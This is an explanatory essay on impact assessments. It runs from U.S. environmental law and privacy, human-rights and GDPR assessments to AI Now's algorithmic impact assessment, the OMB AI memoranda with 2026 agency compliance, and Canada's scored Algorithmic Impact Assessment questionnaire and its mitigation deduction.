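# From algorithmic impact assessments to systemic-risk assessments of frontier AI

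## What an impact assessment is and where the method came from

An impact assessment is a documented study, made before a decision, of what a project or system may do to people or the environment. In 1970 the United States began requiring its federal agencies to make such studies to protect the natural environment. Governments and international bodies later applied the method to privacy, human rights and the handling of personal data. Since 2018 researchers and governments have extended it to automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have carried out a different kind of assessment, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or whether people could lose control of it. The European Union has since required assessments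 of this second kind in its AI Act.

In most impact assessments, the assessor describes the proposal, predicts its effects, sets out measures that would reduce the harmful ones, and passes the document to whoever must decide on the proposal. An assessment done after the money is spent can do little more than record the damage.

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) make a good worked example. In 1978 a company applied for a permit to run a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Before deciding, the U.S. Forest Service wrote a study of almost 150 pages with 12 appendices. It compared five levels of development, from no resort at all to 16 lifts carrying 10,500 skiers at a time. It covered 75 species and predicted that within a decade 31 would decline on the mountain and 24 would increase. The hardest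 question was how the resort would affect the mule deer that wintered in the valley below. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half, and the study included both views. It listed measures such as zoning rules and tax incentives to keep houses off the deer's winter range, but nearly all of them could be carried out only by the county or the state. It recommended a slightly smaller resort, and in 1984 the regional forester approved the permit.

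### The environmental impact statement

The Forest Service wrote that study because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required it to. Congress passed the Act in December 1969, and it became law on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to regulate by means of an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in the legal sourcebook of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The idea came from a Senate hearing in April 1969, where witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, urged senators to add something "action-forcing" to what was otherwise a statement of policy. The House bill had no such requirement, and the two chambers settled on the Senate's version.

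Under the original text, an agency that proposes a major action with significant effects on the environment must write a detailed statement on five matters:

- the environmental impact of the action
- the harm that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead
- the alternatives
- the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly

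The assessor is therefore the agency that wants to act or must decide whether to let someone else act. It has to seek comments from other agencies and publish both the statement and the comments. In the Methow Valley case, the Forest Service circulated a draft in 1982, and the final version included critical comments from the game department, a local citizens' group and Friends of the Earth, among others.

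After that the agency makes its own decision. The pressure on it comes mostly from lawsuits, in which opponents argue that it failed to write a required statement or wrote an inadequate one. ACUS notes that even after 45 years agencies frequently lost these suits, and that the judge would then halt the project until the agency had completed the procedure. Developers with loans and construction schedules have good reason to fear such delays.

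### A duty to assess and a duty to avoid harm

Opponents who win such a suit get a better document. Whether they can also get a better decision depends on whether the duty at issue is what lawyers call procedural or substantive. A procedural duty governs how someone reaches a decision, such as by requiring studies, consultation or publication. A substantive duty limits what the decision may be, such as by forbidding an agency to wipe out a species.

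The opponents of the ski resort won in the appeals court. The court held that the Forest Service could not call the effect on the deer "minor" based on protective measures that nobody had yet designed, and that NEPA required agencies to act against the harm. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. The justices wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had properly studied the consequences, NEPA would have allowed it to approve the resort even if it meant losing the entire herd.

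The justices reasoned that the procedure would still affect decisions, since an agency that must publish the harm it foresees comes under pressure to reduce it. They also pointed to other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, that do limit what agencies may do. And in this case the county and the state controlled the land where the deer wintered, so requiring a finished protection plan would have left a federal agency unable to act until those governments decided what to do.

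In *Arbitrary and Capricious*, Houck (2020), an environmental lawyer at Tulane University, argues that the ruling "reduced NEPA to a ritual". He first cites the Act's text. Just before the clause on impact statements, Congress directed that all federal laws "shall be interpreted and administered" in line with the Act's environmental policies, to the fullest extent possible. He also cites the hearing at which Caldwell and Senator Henry Jackson, the bill's lead sponsor, agreed that the Act's goals would be mere declarations without a requirement to implement them. Courts at first agreed with this reading, at least partly. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that judges could overturn a decision that clearly gave too little weight to the environment, and by Houck's count nine appeals courts had accepted some such review by 1979. He says the Supreme Court then ended this review through remarks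 in cases that were decided on other questions. When the Court rejected such review in a 1980 dispute over a Manhattan housing project, Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, objecting that judges would be left with the "essentially mindless task" of checking whether an agency had "considered" the environment.

The Methow Valley study partly supports the complaint. Two federal agencies had warned the Forest Service that the measures in its draft were things other people could do, and that no one had committed to doing them. The study still relied on those measures when it played down the harm. Houck writes as an advocate, and a stronger reading would probably have stopped few projects, since even the 1971 court said that the Act might not require a particular result in a given case. But his history does establish that judges chose a purely procedural reading over a respectable alternative.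 A legislature that borrows the method can attach a substantive duty to it.

American law has since moved further in the procedural direction. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on an 88-mile railway in Utah and called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock," as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The vote was 8 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The justices told judges to defer substantially to agencies. They also held that the agency need not study the effects of other projects at either end of the line that are separate in time or place. This narrows the duty to assess as well, since an agency can now leave more of the consequences out of the document.

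A duty that is only procedural may still have effects. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal published by the AI Now Institute, concede that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but report that observers credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, cite an older study of the same process that found it helped development projects along. Both can be true, because an agency that has learned to write good statements may pick better sites and also have an easier time in court.

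### Privacy, human rights and personal data

Privacy impact assessments apply the method to records about people. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to write one before it builds or buys a computer system that holds information about identifiable individuals. The agency describes what it will collect and why, who it will share the information with, and how it will protect it. A senior agency official reviews the document, and the agency publishes it where practicable. The Act sets no limit on how intrusive a system may be, so this is again a duty to assess.

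Human-rights assessment took a different form, because its main subjects are companies, many of which operate in countries where the law protects people poorly. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to practise "due diligence". Companies should look for actual and potential harm to people's rights in their operations, act on what they find, check whether the action worked, and tell outsiders how they are dealing with it. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives assessments of individual mines, including one in Eritrea, as examples of human-rights assessments. Facebook commissioned a human-rights assessment of its role in Myanmar.

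Watkins and colleagues write that in a human rights impact assessment, a company usually hires human-rights experts to analyse its business and then chooses voluntarily how to act on their report. They also class these assessments among those carried out after the activity has begun, which stretches the idea of a study made before a decision. The Guiding Principles do contain a substantive standard, since they expect companies to avoid infringing people's rights, but they are not binding law and no court enforces them. Under NEPA, by contrast, courts enforce the procedure, but the law sets no standard for the outcome.

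The data protection impact assessment comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out an assessment before starting any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. Cases that always require an assessment include the extensive, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them, so Article 35 already covers many automated decision systems.

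If the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the national data protection authority, which can advise changes or forbid the processing. No one has that power under NEPA, but fewer people see these assessments than see those done under NEPA. Reisman and colleagues objected that the assessments are not made public and that outside researchers do not review them. They wanted public release and outside review for systems that public agencies use.

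Who receives an impact assessment and what they can do about it matter more than the quality of the analysis. Watkins and colleagues, who compared environmental, privacy, data protection, human-rights and fiscal assessments, describe this relationship using the terms "actor" and "forum". The actor builds or runs the system and gives an account of its effects. The forum judges the account and can demand changes. Under the GDPR, the forum is the data protection authority. For an environmental statement, it is mainly the courts, with the public supplying the arguments. A company that commissions a human-rights report is often both the actor and the forum.

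They also warn about the word "impact". In their analysis, an impact stands in for a harm and captures only the part that an institution has found a way to record. A city can estimate a building project's effect on tax revenue fairly easily, but its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community is much harder to estimate, so the assessment tends to include only the first. Weighing costs against benefits can then make matters worse, because a small gain for many people may outweigh, on paper, a severe loss for a few.

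### Two families of AI assessment

The AI assessments of the past decade fall into two families. In the first, the assessor looks at a system that someone will use on people, such as a program that ranks applicants for public housing, and considers whether it will treat them wrongly. This family includes AI Now's 2018 proposal for public agencies, Canada's assessments of automated decisions, and the EU's fundamental-rights impact assessments. In the second family, the assessor looks at a model's dangerous capabilities, often before anyone has decided what to use the model for. Anyone may be at risk, including people who never encounter the system.

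Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work. If a software firm sells a program for sorting job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The Act also uses the term general-purpose AI model for one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. In the first family of assessments, the assessor is often the deployer, who knows where and on whom the system will operate. In the second, it is the provider of a general-purpose model, who knows the model well but can only guess at most of its eventual uses.

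The evidence differs too. The second family relies heavily on model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do, including deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous abilities. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A ski resort can't be tested this way, so its environmental statement has to be based on surveys, comparable projects and expert judgement.

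The origins of the first family are easy to document. Reisman and colleagues state that their proposal draws directly on environmental, data protection, privacy and human-rights assessments, and Mantelero traces the EU's fundamental-rights assessment to the last three. The second family, the assessments of dangerous capabilities, is harder to place. Its documents also describe their subject, predict harm, list safeguards and inform a decision on whether to go ahead, but any careful study of a hazard would do the same. The terminology is little help, since Mantelero observes that EU legislation on digital technology does not distinguish between "impact assessment" and "risk assessment". He also describes the AI Act as primarily a product-safety law, and industrial regulation has its own long history of risk checks. The question is whether the designers of the second family took their method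 from the older impact assessments or reached a similar one by another route.

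## AI Now's 2018 proposal for public agencies

In April 2018 Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, published a procedure for public agencies to assess automated decision systems before adopting them. They called it an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). They had in mind police forces that forecast crime, courts that score defendants on their risk of reoffending, and school districts that rate teachers with statistical models. Few agencies had any duty to disclose such systems, and most of what the public knew about them came from journalists, researchers and public-records requests.

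In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst, writing about discrimination in predictive policing, had proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" modelled on environmental impact statements. Before adopting a product, a department would have to compare how well the available products worked and whether they might discriminate. Reisman and colleagues credit Selbst and describe their proposal as a complement to his. Theirs covers every kind of public agency and gives outsiders a larger role.

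### The five steps

The assessment begins before the agency commits to a system, because the agency can still bargain with the seller then and elected officials can still refuse. Outsiders had no such chance in New Orleans, where the data-analysis company Palantir gave its software to the police department free of charge in 2012. The gift was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. In February 2018 a journalist revealed that the police had used the software for predictive policing, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Police in Seattle got a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and forces in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance tools with money from private police foundations. Reisman and colleagues suggest building the assessment into an agency's normal purchasing process, but they also insist on one however the agency acquires a system,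 since gifts and grants bypass that process.

The agency then makes four disclosures, in this order:

- its own definition of "automated decision system"
- each system it uses or plans to use, with its purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable
- a self-assessment of each system, covering errors, bias and harm to the people affected, and what the agency will do about them
- a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system

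The definition of an automated decision system comes first because it determines what the agency has to assess. If it is too broad, an official who runs a spell-checker over her meeting notes needs an AIA for the spell-checker. If it is too narrow, it leaves out the software that assigns children to schools. The wording can also exclude systems by accident. The GDPR, for example, defines profiling as the evaluation of a person, which would not cover software that predicts crime by location. Reisman and colleagues want the definition to include the people around the software too, since a risk score affects people through the judge who reads it. An agency would have to publish its definition even if it believed it had no such systems, so that outsiders could dispute that belief.

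The list of systems addresses a lack of knowledge both inside and outside government. A media law class at the University of Maryland sent records requests to all fifty states about algorithms that score criminal defendants, and the students sometimes had to explain to officials what these algorithms were.

The agency writes a detailed version of its self-assessment for experts and a plain summary for everyone else. It is supposed to talk to the affected communities before the formal comment period and explain why the system will have "a net positive impact" on them. This test is demanding on paper, but the agency itself judges whether it has met it.

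Outside researchers would look for what the agency missed. Reisman and colleagues don't think it is enough to give people a right to an explanation of their own case. An explanation of a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 percent of the people officers stopped and frisked were Black or Latino. Researchers need data on whole groups, such as the training data or a record of past decisions, and often don't need the source code. They would get access soon after deployment, perhaps within six months, and would publish their findings. That is late for anyone the system harms in its first months, although outsiders could use the comment period to ask for an earlier review.

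Vendors often answer such requests by claiming trade secrecy. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a product may have commercial value, but doubt that the system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's assessment do. They propose that agencies raise the issue before signing a contract, and require vendors to waive secrecy over testing and over unequal effects on different groups. They think a vendor that objects to outside review has revealed a conflict with public accountability. This approach depends on the agency's willingness to buy from another vendor or do without the system.

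Public comment follows the disclosures and is meant to catch harms that officials would not think of. As an example, Reisman and colleagues write that residents of a historically Black neighbourhood in Corpus Christi, Texas, won a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration because the environmental assessment for a highway had failed to anticipate that the road would segregate them further. The example is awkward for their purpose because environmental impact statements already go out for comment, so a comment period can't be enough to prevent such failures, and the residents got their settlement by filing a complaint.

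Under the proposal, members of the public can complain to an oversight body, and then to a court, if an agency hides a system, accepts a vendor's sweeping secrecy claims or writes a poor self-assessment. These are procedural faults, and American judges already send environmental statements back for faults of that kind. But Reisman and colleagues go further and say the public should be able to keep a system out of use "when it fails to benefit affected communities". That would limit the decision itself, and the U.S. Supreme Court has refused to read such a limit into environmental law. They don't explain how a judge would tell whether a system benefits a community, or what should happen when communities disagree. They point to Santa Clara County in California, where a 2016 law requires the elected board of supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. That leaves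 the judgement to politicians, who are arguably better placed than judges to make it.

Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. Software gets updated, officials find new uses for it, and researchers find new ways to test it. If nothing important has changed, a short update would be enough.

### The harms in view

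All the harms in the proposal come from decisions that officials make about people. One is disparate impact, in which a rule or system that looks neutral burdens one group more than others. Another is the loss of due process, a person's right to know the grounds of a government decision and to contest it. Teachers in Houston sued over their schools' use of the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores were right. Even an accurate system could therefore violate due process if the people it scores cannot check the results.

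Reisman and colleagues also distinguish two ways a biased system can hurt a group. In a harm of allocation, the group loses a resource or an opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code. In a harm of representation, the system reinforces a group's low standing, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job. Their example is Google's photo service, which automatically labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas".

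Research on algorithmic bias had concentrated on harms of allocation, such as refused mortgages, but AI Now wanted agencies to also consider harms of representation, such as insults. Allocation is easier to study because a refusal leaves a record, and an auditor can compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods. Nobody keeps a comparable record of insults, and the people who would notice one may not work at the agency. The proposal has no measure for representational harms and relies on the comment period to identify them.

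### Who would do the checking

Reisman and colleagues write that, without oversight, an AIA could become a formality that agencies complete and forget. Their main protection against this is the public challenge. They also foresee that outside review could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities that help them. In-house auditors would be paid, but might come to share the interests of the people they audit.

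AI Now suggests that legislators set money aside for outside auditors, support community boards that review research proposals, or fund an independent body for the whole government. This body would be something like the office of an inspector general, who in the United States works inside a government department but reports on it with some independence. These measures would cost an agency little compared with the systems themselves, but they all require a legislature to act. A city that adopted only the self-assessment would keep the cheapest part of the proposal but lose the outside scrutiny on which the rest depends.

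### New York City and Congress

The New York City Council considered a bill that would have let individuals audit decisions made with their own data. Reisman and colleagues thought this too weak to uncover larger patterns. The council instead created the country's first task force to recommend how agencies should account for their automated decision systems. AI Now published an early version of the AIA in February 2018 and urged the task force to consider it. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members that May, including Whittaker.

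The task force did not assess any systems. The law that created it did not require the city to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police operations. In April 2019 two members, the researchers Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, complained to the council that the city had not given the task force information about the systems it was using. The final report, in November 2019, made general recommendations, including a central office to oversee such systems, but did not list the ones the city used. De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer.

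In December AI Now published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by Rashida Richardson, with its own record of the process and recommendations for New York and other governments. AI Now was not a neutral observer, because it had had a member on the task force and the city had not adopted its framework. But the list was in fact missing, and AI Now had thought that disclosing such a list would by itself "go a long way".

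In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which applied the idea to companies instead of public agencies. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies and data brokers assess their high-risk systems for accuracy, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. The bill covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people. They would have had to fix the problems they found within a reasonable time, which is more than American environmental law requires of federal agencies. But they would have had to consult outside experts only where reasonably possible, and could have kept the assessments secret. The sponsors introduced longer versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, with a public repository of summary information, but none has become law.

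### Impact assessments in federal agencies

Federal agencies did get a requirement without new legislation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that March. It required agencies to follow "minimum practices", including an AI impact assessment, for any use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, get an extension or a waiver, or stop using the system, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explained.

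The 2024 memorandum limited which systems agencies could use. According to Crowell, another law firm, an agency had to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, reduce any disparity that perpetuated discrimination, and stop using the system for its decisions if the agency could not reduce the risk of discrimination. It also had to consult affected communities, and to stop using the system if their feedback persuaded it that the system did more harm than good. Advocacy groups had wanted more openness. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024), published that January, called for agencies to publish their impact assessments as far as the law allowed.

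After the change of administration, civil-rights groups led by the ACLU (2025) asked for the practices to stay. They pointed out that Congress had itself ordered agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, and had ordered OMB to give guidance on discriminatory effects. In April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The title suggests a sharper break than the text contains. Agencies must still complete an AI impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" use, which now means one where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. In the assessment, OMB requires:

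- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any planned measures against them
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

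An agency that fails to follow the minimum practices must stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice, but has to justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. Small pilot projects are exempt.

OMB has dropped some of its 2024 safeguards. Agencies must describe any data on legally protected groups and plan against harms such as unlawful discrimination, but OMB no longer requires them to measure disparities between groups or to abandon a system whose discriminatory effect they can't reduce. The heading on consultation has also changed, from "affected communities and the public" in 2024, as quoted by the World Privacy Forum (2024), to "End Users and the Public" in 2025, and an end user may well be the official operating the system.

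The federal requirement covers the self-assessment in AI Now's proposal fairly well and the rest thinly. The public can read an annual inventory of uses and short summaries of the waivers, but OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessments. The independent reviewer works at the same agency. People can, where appropriate, appeal decisions about themselves, but the memorandum gives them no way to challenge an assessment or the adoption of a system.

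### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for their high-impact uses. They reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it counted research projects it had previously left out.

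Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor reported full compliance, with a single high-impact use. NASA also said it had the proper guardrails around its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

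Other agencies shortened the list. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may well have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant is not obviously a basis for decisions about people. But each agency made the decision itself, a problem AI Now tried to address by having agencies publish and defend their definitions.

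Whether a hiring tool counts as high-impact can depend on the wording of the definition. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening or hiring in federal jobs is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are consistent if a person weighs the applications and the software only helps, because its output is then not a "principal basis" for the decision. That requires the person to have enough time to weigh them. In October an official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. OMB's 2025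 memorandum counts systems that merely inform a decision among the sources of risk, but it requires assessment only of those that are a principal basis for one.

Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and match the pictures against a biometric database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had a year's notice, and similar practices had been in force under the previous administration.

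Most of these accounts come from the agencies themselves, but the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration has provided an outside check on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its auditors examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under earlier guidance. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. Staff told the auditors that they had tested the data, and they may have, but a reviewer can't use an undocumented test. The five systems are a small sample of an inventory of 225, which is itself incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that the inventory left out several AI tools that officials said were helping to build criminal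 tax cases.

In 2026, an inspector general did roughly what AI Now had hoped such an office would do, though for one agency and after deployment. The IRS agreed with the findings and promised to complete the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

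## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's federal departments assess automated decision systems by filling in a scored questionnaire. The score places a system on one of four levels, which determine what the department must do before using it on the public. At the lowest level, the department must give people little more than a general explanation on a website, while at the highest it needs approval from a committee of cabinet ministers. The requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The directive is about five years older than the OMB memorandum that required American agencies to write AI impact assessments.

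The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees the government's spending and administration, issued the directive as an internal rule for departments, so Parliament did not vote on it. Its staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain the questionnaire and write the guidance.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a dated list of its own work, dates the start of drafting the directive to October 2017, four months before AI Now released an early version of its proposal. The directive therefore did not begin as a response to AI Now. The questionnaire could still have drawn on AI Now's proposal, since the list first mentions an "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" alongside consultations in Toronto and Montreal in autumn 2018.

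### Which systems the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, which is exempt under the law that created it. Nor does it cover the Canadian Armed Forces, which do not count as a department, although the Department of National Defence does. Companies have no duties under the directive except those that a department writes into a contract.

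A covered institution must assess any system that makes an "administrative decision" or helps an official make one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 version) defines this as a decision that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". Examples include deciding who gets a benefit or a permit, who may enter Canada, who gets a government job and whom to investigate.

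A department must assess software even if it only helps a person make the final decision, for example by scoring an applicant, estimating the probability of fraud or summarising a file. This requirement is much broader than the American "principal basis" test. The Secretariat lists a résumé-screening tool that filters candidates for interview as a covered system, but the American rules may not cover it.

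The directive also covers simple software, since a department can automate someone's judgement with a few if-then rules. The Secretariat excludes programs whose rules leave no room for judgement, such as one that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age. The directive does cover a program that sorts applications by apparent complexity using machine-generated criteria.

The directive does not apply to systems in test environments. The Secretariat says the requirements should not burden researchers or discourage departments from exploring the technology. A pilot that contributes to decisions about even a few real people counts as production, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling its system a trial. The exclusion makes sense if a system can harm people only through the decisions it contributes to, because a model that scores old files in a laboratory isn't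 used to refuse anyone a benefit. The model could still expose personal information in those files, and the privacy and security rules continue to apply.

The directive has two larger gaps. It covers only systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified since, and retraining a model usually doesn't count as a significant modification. It also excludes national security systems, though the Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as they can without endangering security.

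### From answers to a score

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood on 28 May 2026, the department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before it puts the system into use. It then publishes the second version on the government's open-data portal.

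The 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and 41 further questions produce a separate mitigation score:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
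| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The Secretariat published the wording of the questions in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). In the project area, the department explains why it wants to automate, whether it considered doing the work without automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The questions about alternatives resemble the alternatives section of an environmental impact statement. In the algorithm area, the department reports whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain, and whether it uses traits such as race or sex, or proxies for them.

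The impact questions cover how long a decision's effects last, whether they are reversible, and how severely they could affect people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, or the sustainability of an ecosystem. The department must also identify any group that would suffer most, and say how bad it would be for someone if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. The data questions cover personal information, security classification, possible bias and whether the training data represent the people the department serves.

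The tool assigns points to the options that the department selects. In its notes on the tool's open-source code, the Government of Canada gives an example in which "Yes" is worth three points and "No" is worth none. The department also writes explanations, which outsiders can read in the published assessment, but these do not affect the score.

The tool then converts the points to a percentage of the maximum:

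- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 percent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 percent

Because the questionnaire adds up points across areas, mild answers in other areas can offset a very bad answer in one. A system that got all 52 impact points, meaning that it could do grave and permanent damage to people, and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent and be rated Level II. No real system would score that way, since a decision with grave effects would also get points for its subject and probably for its data. But the data questions can still outweigh the questions about harm to people. A system with the worst possible answers in every other area but no data points would get 114 points, or 67 percent, which is too low for Level IV. AI developers later adopted a different kind of trigger, the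 capability threshold, which a model can cross with a single dangerous ability.

The names of the levels do not show that the score also measures the riskiness of the context and the data. The 2023 directive describes Level II entirely by its effects on people and ecosystems, as "moderate" and mostly reversible and short-term. In a draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed adding these factors to the description of each level, which would reflect the score more accurately.

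### What each level requires

These are the main requirements in the 2023 directive:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Also to each person refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
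| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department. From Level II, the department must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and other identities, and from Level III, its staff must complete training courses.

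At every level, a department must also consult its lawyers, test for bias before putting the system into use, monitor its results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must keep the right to test a vendor's software for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. AI Now had wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy, and this clause partly achieves that, although the government decides when outsiders get access.

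The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to the person affected by a decision. At Levels I and II, the software may refuse someone a benefit with no official involved, but from Level III up, a person has to make the final decision and the head of the department has to approve the system. The 2024 draft would have kept that boundary while adding duties at the lower two levels, including a public notice at Level I and approval by the assistant deputy minister at both. Officials would also have taken part in quality assurance at both levels and been able to override the system.

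### The 15 percent deduction

If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available points on the mitigation questions, the tool deducts 15 percent from the department's raw impact score.

A system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53 percent, which places it at Level III. To lower that score, the department needs at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 points. With 61 the score stays at 90, but with 62 it falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II. That one point removes the requirements for a person to make the final decision and for the deputy head's approval.

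The deduction lowers the level only for systems near the bottom of a band, with raw scores of roughly 26 to 29 percent, 51 to 58 percent, or 76 to 88 percent. The last range is the widest because the deduction, at 15 percent of the raw score, grows with the score. A system with 148 of the 169 risk points can drop from Level IV to Level III. The department then no longer needs the ministers' approval, but it must still keep a person in charge of each decision.

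There is a reasonable case for the rule. Safeguards do reduce risk, and a department that gets credit for them has a reason to plan them early. The threshold is high, and the discount is modest. But a sceptic might question whether these particular safeguards reduce what the level is supposed to reflect. The mitigation questions cover audit trails, privacy assessments, consultation, and the process for contesting a decision, among other things. An audit trail makes it easier to discover that the system wrongly refused someone, but if the refusal did irreversible harm, the audit trail does not undo it.

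The deduction is also hard to reconcile with another rule. The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level, and that only a new assessment can change it. But the department fills in the questionnaire again before it puts the system into use, and many of the mitigation questions concern the same kind of measures. A department that starts at Level III could therefore put Level III safeguards in place, earn points for them the second time, and end up at Level II, where some of those safeguards are optional.

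Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and departments earn credit for consulting other officials as well as outsiders. A department that consulted nobody could still reach 62 points, but it would need nearly all of the other 67.

### Unknown answers and outside reviewers

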